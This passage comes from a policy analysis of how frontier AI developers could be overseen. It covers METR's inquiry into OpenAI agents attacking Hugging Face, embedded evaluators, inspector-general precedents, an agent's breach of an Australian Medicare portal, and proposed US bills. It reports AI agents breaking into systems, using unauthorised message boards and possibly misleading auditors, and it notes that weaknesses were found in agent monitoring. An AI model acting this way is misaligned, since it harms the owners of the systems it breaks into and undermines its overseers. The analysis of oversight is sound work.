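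Within those limits, METR had good access, which improved after it pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI first offered two days and about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited the team back twice and supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR checked a random sample of messages and concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. But METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down.

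METR's three-person team had far more material than it could read, so it gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the team took some time to notice, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Evaluators with more time could check more by hand, but they will probably face the same difficulty whenever agents produce evidence faster than people can read it.

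OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to say whether anything important was missing. METR said nothing important was missing apart from the omissions disclosed in the report. The private version contained more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let METR publish 30 and paraphrase others. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

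In a footnote, METR admitted that it depends on good relations with companies. Its investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Air crash investigators don't have to worry about being invited back. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board sets the scope of its own inquiries and can subpoena records.

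### A standard for deeper audits

METR got better terms than many evaluators do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that companies often give evaluators little time, information or access to models. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can trust an audit. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system and corresponds to the best current practice. At AAL-2, the auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and assess the company as a whole, including how it makes decisions about safety. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2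 soon for the leading companies, and acknowledge that nobody can yet audit at the top two levels.

By these levels, METR's inquiry had the depth of an AAL-2 audit on one incident, because METR had the transcripts, but it did not examine how OpenAI makes decisions. METR could test how much of the activity the transcripts covered, but it had mainly OpenAI's word that nobody had redacted them. An AAL-2 audit would help a watchdog most, because a watchdog's disputes with managers are usually about decisions.

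The paper also proposes safeguards to make auditors harder to influence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company, work under standard terms so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before taking a job with a company they had audited. They could also change the scope of an audit when they found something unexpected, which METR could not do at OpenAI. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR and other evaluators that would benefit from more auditing, but those evaluators would also have to follow the stricter rules.

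### Evaluators with desks inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. The White House Accord, which requires an outside auditor, followed later that month.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

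The companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Anthropic's final terms with METR were generous. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team's six members have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require certain narrow kinds of redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing what they cover.

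OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that their access falls well short of what Altman promised.

| Evaluator and company | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
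| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, over four months | Conditions on publishing what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | No publication of results on models used only internally |
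| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysing models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

None of OpenAI's four evaluators is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules, which is the first thing an internal watchdog would want an outsider to confirm. OpenAI calls this a first phase. It and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027 of how test results influence decisions to release models.

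The companies also differ in how easily a watchdog could use these evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. An internal auditor there could probably already tell METR about an ignored finding, and METR could investigate it and publish the result. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A watchdog could therefore give Apollo a lead, but managers might be able to keep the watchdog's testimony out of the report.

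Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if the dismissals were justified, a cautious auditor would now want written permission before speaking to an evaluator. SB 53's protection for staff who go to a federal authority plausibly covers a report to CAISI, but not one to METR, which is a private organisation.

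### Who pays, and who gains from bad news

An evaluator has a better reason to look for problems than a trustee or company director does, because evaluators build their reputations by finding them. METR's income also doesn't depend on pleasing developers. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR accepts free use of companies' models but no payment for its work.

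Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, was a weaker choice on this test. Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work, and Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should be its embedded evaluator. They would like the work themselves, but they are right. Accenture might accept losing an evaluation contract, but a report that angered Anthropic could also damage the larger partnership.

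Better funding won't remove all the limits on evaluators' competence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is "very difficult" to know whether test results hold outside the setting of the test. Evaluators can check controls more reliably. In October 2026, METR and Redwood reported that they had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

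### Can publication substitute for authority?

An evaluator can't fine a company, replace its directors or delay a model. It also can't see what the company is doing if the company withdraws access. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, Anthropic paused outside cyber testing in the summer of 2026, after its models had broken into real computer systems during evaluations, and later resumed it. The pause was a sensible precaution, but the decision was Anthropic's. Critics say an evaluator that depends on the company for access can't be a second principal alongside it.

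The usual reply is that publishing gives evaluators power, because customers, investors and officials can act on what they read. METR's dealings with Anthropic give this reply some support. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a company report arguing that the risks from AI automating its own research were low, and said the report did not adequately support that conclusion. It also criticised the size and wording of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic still supplied METR with internal data from mid-August to late October, and in October it added the employee-like access.

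METR published two more reports on 5 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In an August report, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report stated this less confidently, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

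METR compared what managers told the public with what they knew and published the difference, which is close to what a second principal should do with a watchdog's finding. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied at length within hours. He promised a report on the company's compliance with its own safety policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

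However, readers had to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details would help other developers go faster too. That is a good argument, and it will apply to many of the most worrying findings. METR's candour also hasn't yet stopped an Anthropic release, so nobody knows how the company would treat an evaluator whose report did.

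Publication can also bring in people who do have authority. In September, METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The attack was public before METR reported on it, so the lawsuit might have happened anyway. But a detailed independent account makes it harder for a company to dispute what its agents did.

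The earlier example, with its gain of 10, reporting probability of 0.8 and penalty of 50, can show how well this indirect power deters management from burying a finding. An evaluator can't impose that penalty, so after the watchdog reports, the evaluator has to publish and somebody with authority has to respond. If the evaluator publishes 90% of what it learns and *r* is the chance of a response, management's expected loss is 0.8 × 0.9 × *r* × 50, or 36*r*. This exceeds the gain once *r* is above about 28%. If redactions and approval rights reduce the published share to 40%, *r* has to be above 62.5%.

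To protect secrets without losing so many findings, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor publish a summary and give the complete report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to a regulator. The regulator could then act on evidence that the company has good reason to keep from its competitors.

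## Could a legislature oversee an AI company's watchdog itself?

If an AI company's watchdog could report directly to Congress, it would not need a substitute. No wholly private American business has a statutory inspector general (IG). But Congress has put one inside Amtrak, which operates as a company, and another IG spent years investigating private firms that took public money in the 2008 bank rescue.

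### Amtrak and the bank rescue

Congress created Amtrak, the national passenger railway, in 1970 and told it to operate for profit. It has had an inspector general (IG) since 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service. Amtrak's board appoints the IG, and the IG's reports go on to Congress.

Congress can influence Amtrak in several ways. The railway has needed federal money every year since its first trains ran in 1971. The Department of Transportation owns all its preferred shares, and the president appoints most of its directors with the Senate's consent.

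Managers still tried to control the watchdog. In 2009 the IG, Fred Weiderhold, abruptly retired after a law firm he had hired reported that company policies were undermining his office. For instance, Amtrak's lawyers were screening documents before his investigators could see them. Members of Congress looked into the matter, and from fiscal 2010 Congress gave the office its own appropriation, whereas IGs at smaller federal bodies usually get their money from the body's own account.

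In 2023 Amtrak's inspector general reported that the company's new high-speed trains were about three years late and that every one built by then had defects. An AI company's watchdog might report similar problems with a model that managers were eager to launch.

However, Amtrak is private mainly in form. The Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that it counts as part of the government for constitutional purposes, because the government created it to serve public goals and keeps the power to appoint most of its directors. No frontier AI developer has that relationship with the government.

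When Congress authorised $700 billion for the bank rescue in October 2008, it also created a special inspector general, based in the Treasury, to track how the money was used. The president appointed the inspector general with the Senate's consent, and the office reported to Congress every quarter. It could investigate the rescued companies, even though they were private, because they had taken public funds and a statute let it examine what they did with them.

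In early 2009 the Treasury doubted that anyone could usefully track how banks spent the money. The special IG, Neil Barofsky, wrote to about 360 banks to ask how they had spent it, and they replied. His office also helped stop $553 million from going to Colonial BancGroup, an Alabama bank involved in a large mortgage fraud. The office says its investigations recovered more than $11 billion, though other agencies worked on many of the same cases.

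One of those cases was about safety. General Motors, which had taken rescue money, agreed in 2015 to pay $900 million for hiding a faulty ignition switch from its regulator. The company's compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths. The special inspector general's investigators worked on the case with the FBI and others, but they joined after the scandal had become public. The office was not an internal watchdog at General Motors, and nobody at the company had a duty to warn it.

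The special IG's office has since closed, but ordinary IGs can also investigate contractors and grant recipients. In 2014 Congress let the Transportation Department's IG oversee the Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority, a non-federal body that leases its two airports from the federal government. In all these cases, the government had supplied money or property that the organisation wanted.

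AI developers want less from the government than Amtrak does. In June and July 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Congress could require companies with such contracts to have a watchdog that reports to Congress. But a developer could give up a contract of that size much more easily than Amtrak could give up its subsidy.

### Which of Congress's tools reach a private company

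| Tool | Does it work on a private AI developer? |
|---|---|
| Subpoenas | Yes, if the inquiry could inform legislation |
| Public hearings | Yes, though witnesses can decline unless Congress subpoenas them |
| New laws | Yes, but normally both chambers and the president must agree |
| Conditions on government contracts | Only if the company wants the contracts |
| Setting its budget | No |
| Confirming its senior officers | No |

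The two missing tools are the ones Congress uses most routinely. Every agency has to request money each year, which gives legislators a regular occasion to ask what happened to an inspector general's recommendations. Legislators would have to create such an occasion for a private company.

Subpoenas are powerful but can be slow. In 2015 Senate investigators subpoenaed Backpage, a classified-advertising website they suspected of helping sex traffickers, and the company refused to comply. The Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to go to court, and a judge ordered Backpage to comply that August. The investigators published their findings in January 2017, about 15 months after the subpoena. At the average pace that Gomez and colleagues found, an AI developer could release four major models in that time.

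### Would the Constitution allow it?

Congress can already require private companies to set up internal checks. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts who may sit on a listed company's audit committee, and Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act requires outside auditors to report some illegal acts to a federal agency. Sending a watchdog's reports to Congress rather than an agency looks like a small step. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that congressional appointees may do work of an "investigative and informative nature".

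Congress would be going much further if it also tried to control how the company responds to the watchdog. In the 1980s Congress made the Washington airports authority set up a review board of nine members of Congress, who could veto the authority's decisions. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in 1991. If the veto was executive power, members of Congress could not exercise it, and if it was legislative power, Congress had to pass a law each time. For the same reasons, a committee could read a watchdog's warning about a model but could not order the company to hold the model back.

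Opponents could also object to the watchdog's access. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches of businesses, and a company's own employee can count as a government agent if the law requires them to search. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in 1989 to railways that had to test their crews for drugs, although it upheld the tests because of the danger to the public. In 2021 it held that forcing a business to let outsiders onto its property can amount to taking that property, which requires compensation.

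Supporters can reply that nuclear power plants must provide office space for resident federal inspectors. The 2021 ruling made an exception for health and safety inspections that the government requires in return for a licence. But AI developers don't need a licence to operate, as nuclear plants do, so this precedent would be stronger if Congress first required one.

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to tell the state how they moderated hate speech and misinformation. AI developers could argue that a compulsory opinion on whether their models are safe is just as controversial. That argument would be weaker against a duty to report facts, such as a skipped test or a break-in, since companies in many industries already report accidents.

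Congress could probably require a company to employ a watchdog and send Congress the watchdog's factual findings. A congressional appointee with unlimited access, or with authority to stop a release, would be much harder to defend. The *Slaughter* ruling would also not apply to a watchdog who remained a private employee.

### The Senate writes to OpenAI

On 9 September 2026 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He wrote to Sam Altman with 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Hawley ran the inquiry from the disaster management subcommittee he chairs, which suggests that AI developers don't fit neatly into Congress's committee system.

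The Senate learned of the attack when the public did, after OpenAI disclosed it in July. METR published its assessment on 26 August. Hawley relied on that assessment but complained about its redactions and METR's inability to question the main model, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

Hawley's most serious accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. METR could not settle this because it had not examined when OpenAI found out. Its work mainly covered 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. An internal watchdog with access to staff and records could have answered the question, and a duty to report to Congress might have given Hawley the answer without a letter.

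Party loyalty seems to matter less when legislators are questioning a company rather than the president's administration. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI at about the same time to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI replied to both senators by pointing to its published report, according to the Associated Press story *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (Business Standard, 2026). But President Trump has pushed back against the idea of slowing AI development, which may make some Republicans less willing to press the companies.

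Hawley's letter also had less legal force than a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, the day before Hawley's deadline, as part of a broader inquiry into incidents involving its models (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). California had sued the company by November.

Congress has been slow to turn this kind of attention into law. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI over three years, including on safeguards, but Congress did little about it. A children's online safety bill has repeatedly stalled despite support from both parties. Even OpenAI is now urging Congress to require incident reports, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

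Staff could also go to Congress directly. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who report dangers or violations to Congress or federal authorities. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

### The Medicare portal breach

Australia's parliament found out about another incident even later. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent read public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records.

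| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 20 August | Both houses of parliament set up a joint committee on AI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
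| 24 September | The prime minister announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, testifies to the committee |

Most of these dates come from emails and texts that the government released in November after a senator asked for them (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The public announcement came in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

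OpenAI therefore took at least 29 days to tell the government after documenting the breach. It then emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and that this was a mistake. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI itself found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review its agents' past behaviour.

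A government official told the minister's office he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides consented. A parliament that relies on ministers for information may therefore have to wait for them as well as for the company.

A watchdog with its own channel to parliament could have shortened both delays. If OpenAI had faced a rule like the seven-day letter, and the seven days had started on 12 August, parliament would have heard by 19 August, the day before it voted to set up the AI committee.

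The committee did well once it had something to investigate. It got a public apology, and both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome compulsory incident reporting. But Altman declined to appear, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports, and an Australian committee would struggle to compel someone in California to do so.

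OpenAI also started reporting hacks faster. The week before the hearing, it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon had not yet testified, so the publicity probably did more to speed up reporting than the committee's questions did, although he already knew he would have to answer them.

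### Attention between scandals

Australia's AI committee is some evidence that legislators can prepare before a scandal. According to *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026), the opposition proposed the committee and the government supported it. This was three weeks before OpenAI reported the breach. But the committee was set up to study AI in general, including copyright and data centres, and it had no regular reports from inside AI companies that might have helped it decide what to investigate.

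The earlier example, with its gain of 10, reporting probability of 0.8 and penalty of 50, shows why attention between scandals matters. Suppose that one problem in ten becomes a public scandal, and that the legislature acts on 90% of those but only 5% of the rest. It then acts on 13.5% of all reports:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135

Management's expected loss is 0.8 × 0.135 × 50 = 5.4, so it still gains by burying a finding. To deter management, the legislature would have to act on about 18% of the reports that cause no scandal. It would have to act on more than 34% of them to persuade the watchdog in that example, who risked reprisals, to report at all.

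Congress could require an AI company's watchdog to report twice a year to a named committee. The committee would need technical staff to recognize which reports were serious. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, although the Government Accountability Office now does some similar work.

Even then, members of Congress would have little reason to spend time on a skipped test that had hurt nobody. Legislators can at least raise the findings of Amtrak's inspector general in a yearly budget debate, but they would have no such debate for an AI company's watchdog. Direct congressional oversight would probably be intense after a scandal and weak the rest of the time, when a warning could still prevent harm.

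## Can several bodies divide the role between them?

The bodies best able to understand a technical warning are mostly not the ones that can stop a model or that gain most from confronting a company. Several bodies together might pass the four tests, if whoever understands a watchdog's report gets it to someone who can act on it in time.

### How overseers get in each other's way

Economists call it common agency when one party answers to several others. In *Common Agency* (1986), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston modelled overseers who each reward or penalise the same agent without coordinating. They found that the overseers pay as little as possible for the behaviour they get, but that they would usually have chosen different behaviour if they had decided together.

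Avinash Dixit showed in *The Making of Economic Policy* (1996) that incentives get weaker as overseers multiply. In a simple version of the model,

strength of the combined incentive = *B* / (1 + *nk*)

where *B* is what good behaviour is worth to all the overseers together and *n* is their number. The value of *k* is higher when results depend more on luck and when the agent is more afraid of risk. If *k* is 1, a single overseer sets an incentive worth half of *B*, while four set one worth only a fifth of *B* between them. Each considers mainly its own share of the benefit when deciding how hard to push.

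Overseers can also give managers opposing incentives. Investors reward an AI company's managers for launching an AI system, and a regulator may penalise them for launching it too soon, so the incentives partly cancel out. The model fits regulators loosely, because they use fines and orders rather than bonuses, but they face the same temptation to leave the work to someone else.

Sean Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (2009) centres on the temptation for each overseer to leave investigations to the others, since whoever investigates does the work and every overseer benefits from the result. *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (2014), by Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin, found a pattern consistent with this in a survey of US federal executives. Congress had less influence relative to the White House when more committees were involved with an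 agency.

A company that can choose its overseer may choose the most lenient one. In 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, changed its bank's legal status, which put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator with a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the office. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, found that when federal and state examiners took turns inspecting the same American banks on a fixed schedule, the federal ones downgraded banks almost twice as often.

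### Backups and chains

Several overseers may still be better than one, because any of them may fail. Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that government offices with overlapping duties can be more reliable than a single office, just as an aircraft is safer with a spare engine.

In the earlier example, the watchdog reported problems only if the second principal acted on more than 40% of its reports. Suppose three bodies each receive every report, and each independently acts on 30% of them. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so the watchdog reports the problem. But if each relies on the other two and acts on only 10% of reports, the chance falls to about 27% and the watchdog does not. Scott Sagan warned of this kind of shirking in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which asked whether extra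 guards make nuclear sites safer. He also pointed out that backups can fail together if they share a weakness, as overseers do when they all rely on the same managers for information.

This arithmetic assumes that each body could do the whole job. If one has the competence, another the interest and a third the power, oversight works only if all three do their part. If each has a 70% chance of doing so, oversight works only 34% of the time. Divided oversight can therefore be less reliable than oversight by a single body that is moderately good at everything. Three recent American proposals would divide AI oversight in this way.

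### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. The requirement would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would judge whether a company's safety rules and practices are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally.

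The developer would choose and pay the verifier but could not control where the verifier's reports go. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, whereas an inspector general's semiannual report goes to the agency head first. It would also have to send a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that new information had invalidated an earlier favourable finding. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

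Only the Secretary could then suspend the model, at first for up to 45 days, and would have to send Congress a copy of the order within three days. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the verifiers' reports and sue for breaches of the reporting rules. The bill therefore links technical specialists to an official who can suspend a model and to elected lawyers who may want to sue.

The bill would also give verifiers a reason to report bad news. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That is a better incentive than most auditors have. But the bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they were guilty of wilful misconduct, so a verifier that was merely careless would not have to pay damages.

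FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends the arrangement because it uses the industry's specialists and leaves Commerce to set licensing criteria and step in only in an emergency. Commerce would still need capable staff to judge the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists the many rules a new Under Secretary for AI Security would have to write, though the bill contains little about the office itself. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation.

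The company's internal watchdog has no formal place in the chain. The verifier could demand the watchdog's records and interview its staff, but the staff would have no duty to approach the verifier. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation, but the July bill does not.

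The bill would also remove some of the existing backups. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets for federal override. This may change, because Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws and might proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original bill was still in committee, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027.

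### A standards body funded by the industry

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement on 14 July 2026. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), he wants a US-led body to vet frontier models before release and, if necessary, slow the industry down. He bases the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

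AI companies would likewise fund the new body, independent technical experts would review models, and the federal government would oversee the body, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. Industry funding would help the body hire competent staff, since it could pay more than a government office. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

The same story describes a separate plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. It was unclear how the regulator would be funded or what it would test. By October, Bessent was calling on the industry to police itself, and a White House task force had 120 days to report on what the federal government's role should be (The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*). Neither plan has become law.

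Industry funding is the obvious weakness. Three policy researchers criticised it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. According to a Chinese summary of their essay, 虎嗅网's *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026), they worry that the body could become the industry's internal certification department. They would separate standard-writing from evaluation and make companies commit funding as a condition of model approval. They also note that tests of frontier models will produce secrets of national importance, which FINRA never had to handle.

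In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, objects to self-regulation altogether. She argues that Meta's earlier experiments with it seemed designed mainly to keep the government away. FINRA is stricter than those experiments, because brokers have to join and it can fine or expel them. But in 2024 a federal appeals court found that it probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that blocked a model on its own authority would invite a similar challenge.

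FINRA and the SEC have also shown how a chain can fail. Allen Stanford, a Texas financier, sold investors about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates from his bank in Antigua. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2010 that the agency's examiners in Fort Worth had suspected fraud since 1997 and had returned to the firm several times. The agency's enforcement lawyers made no serious effort to investigate until 2005, partly because their superiors preferred quick, simple cases. FINRA had also received warnings, but its staff doubted that the certificates were within its jurisdiction. Although people at both bodies knew enough to be worried, investors kept losing money until 2009.

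### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic confirmed this the same day. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that developers could pay evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. To suspend the model, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

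Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. In June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and a president who disliked a company could misuse a power to shut down its products. A judge is also more independent of the company and the president than the Commerce Secretary is. However, involving a judge adds another step to the process, and a judge cannot start a case without Commerce.

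In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes two responses to the draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although he preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information. He was surprised that it did not require evaluators to have a government licence. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of stronger AI laws, objected that Commerce would have to show that only blocking the model would prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. The draft also requires less than Amodei's suggestion in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the government should authorise and inspect any private evaluators.

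Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the bar for using the power should not be so high that nobody ever does. The company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the bill as still an early, private draft.

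| | FRONTIER Act | Hassabis's standards body | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the checker | The developer | AI companies collectively | The developer |
| Who appoints it | The developer, from a licensed list | Not settled | The developer, from a register |
| Who receives its report | Commerce and the developer simultaneously | Not settled; the government oversees the body | Commerce, if the risk is imminent |
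| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | Perhaps the body itself | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |

### Who should choose the referee?

Both bills would let developers choose the organisation that judges them. LawAI argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. Licensing sets a minimum standard but doesn't remove that incentive, since a developer can still look for the most lenient licensed verifier.

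*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the American advocacy group ARI, would begin with government examiners, because ARI sees no healthy market for private verifiers yet. Once there are enough good ones, a developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. A large difference between their findings would prompt a review. Developers' fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, no verifier could earn too much of its revenue from one developer, and verifiers would have to rotate. The government would always carry out some examinations itself, so it could tell whether the private ones were any good.

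An experiment in Gujarat, India, offers unusually strong evidence for this approach. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories in the study, the regulator instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

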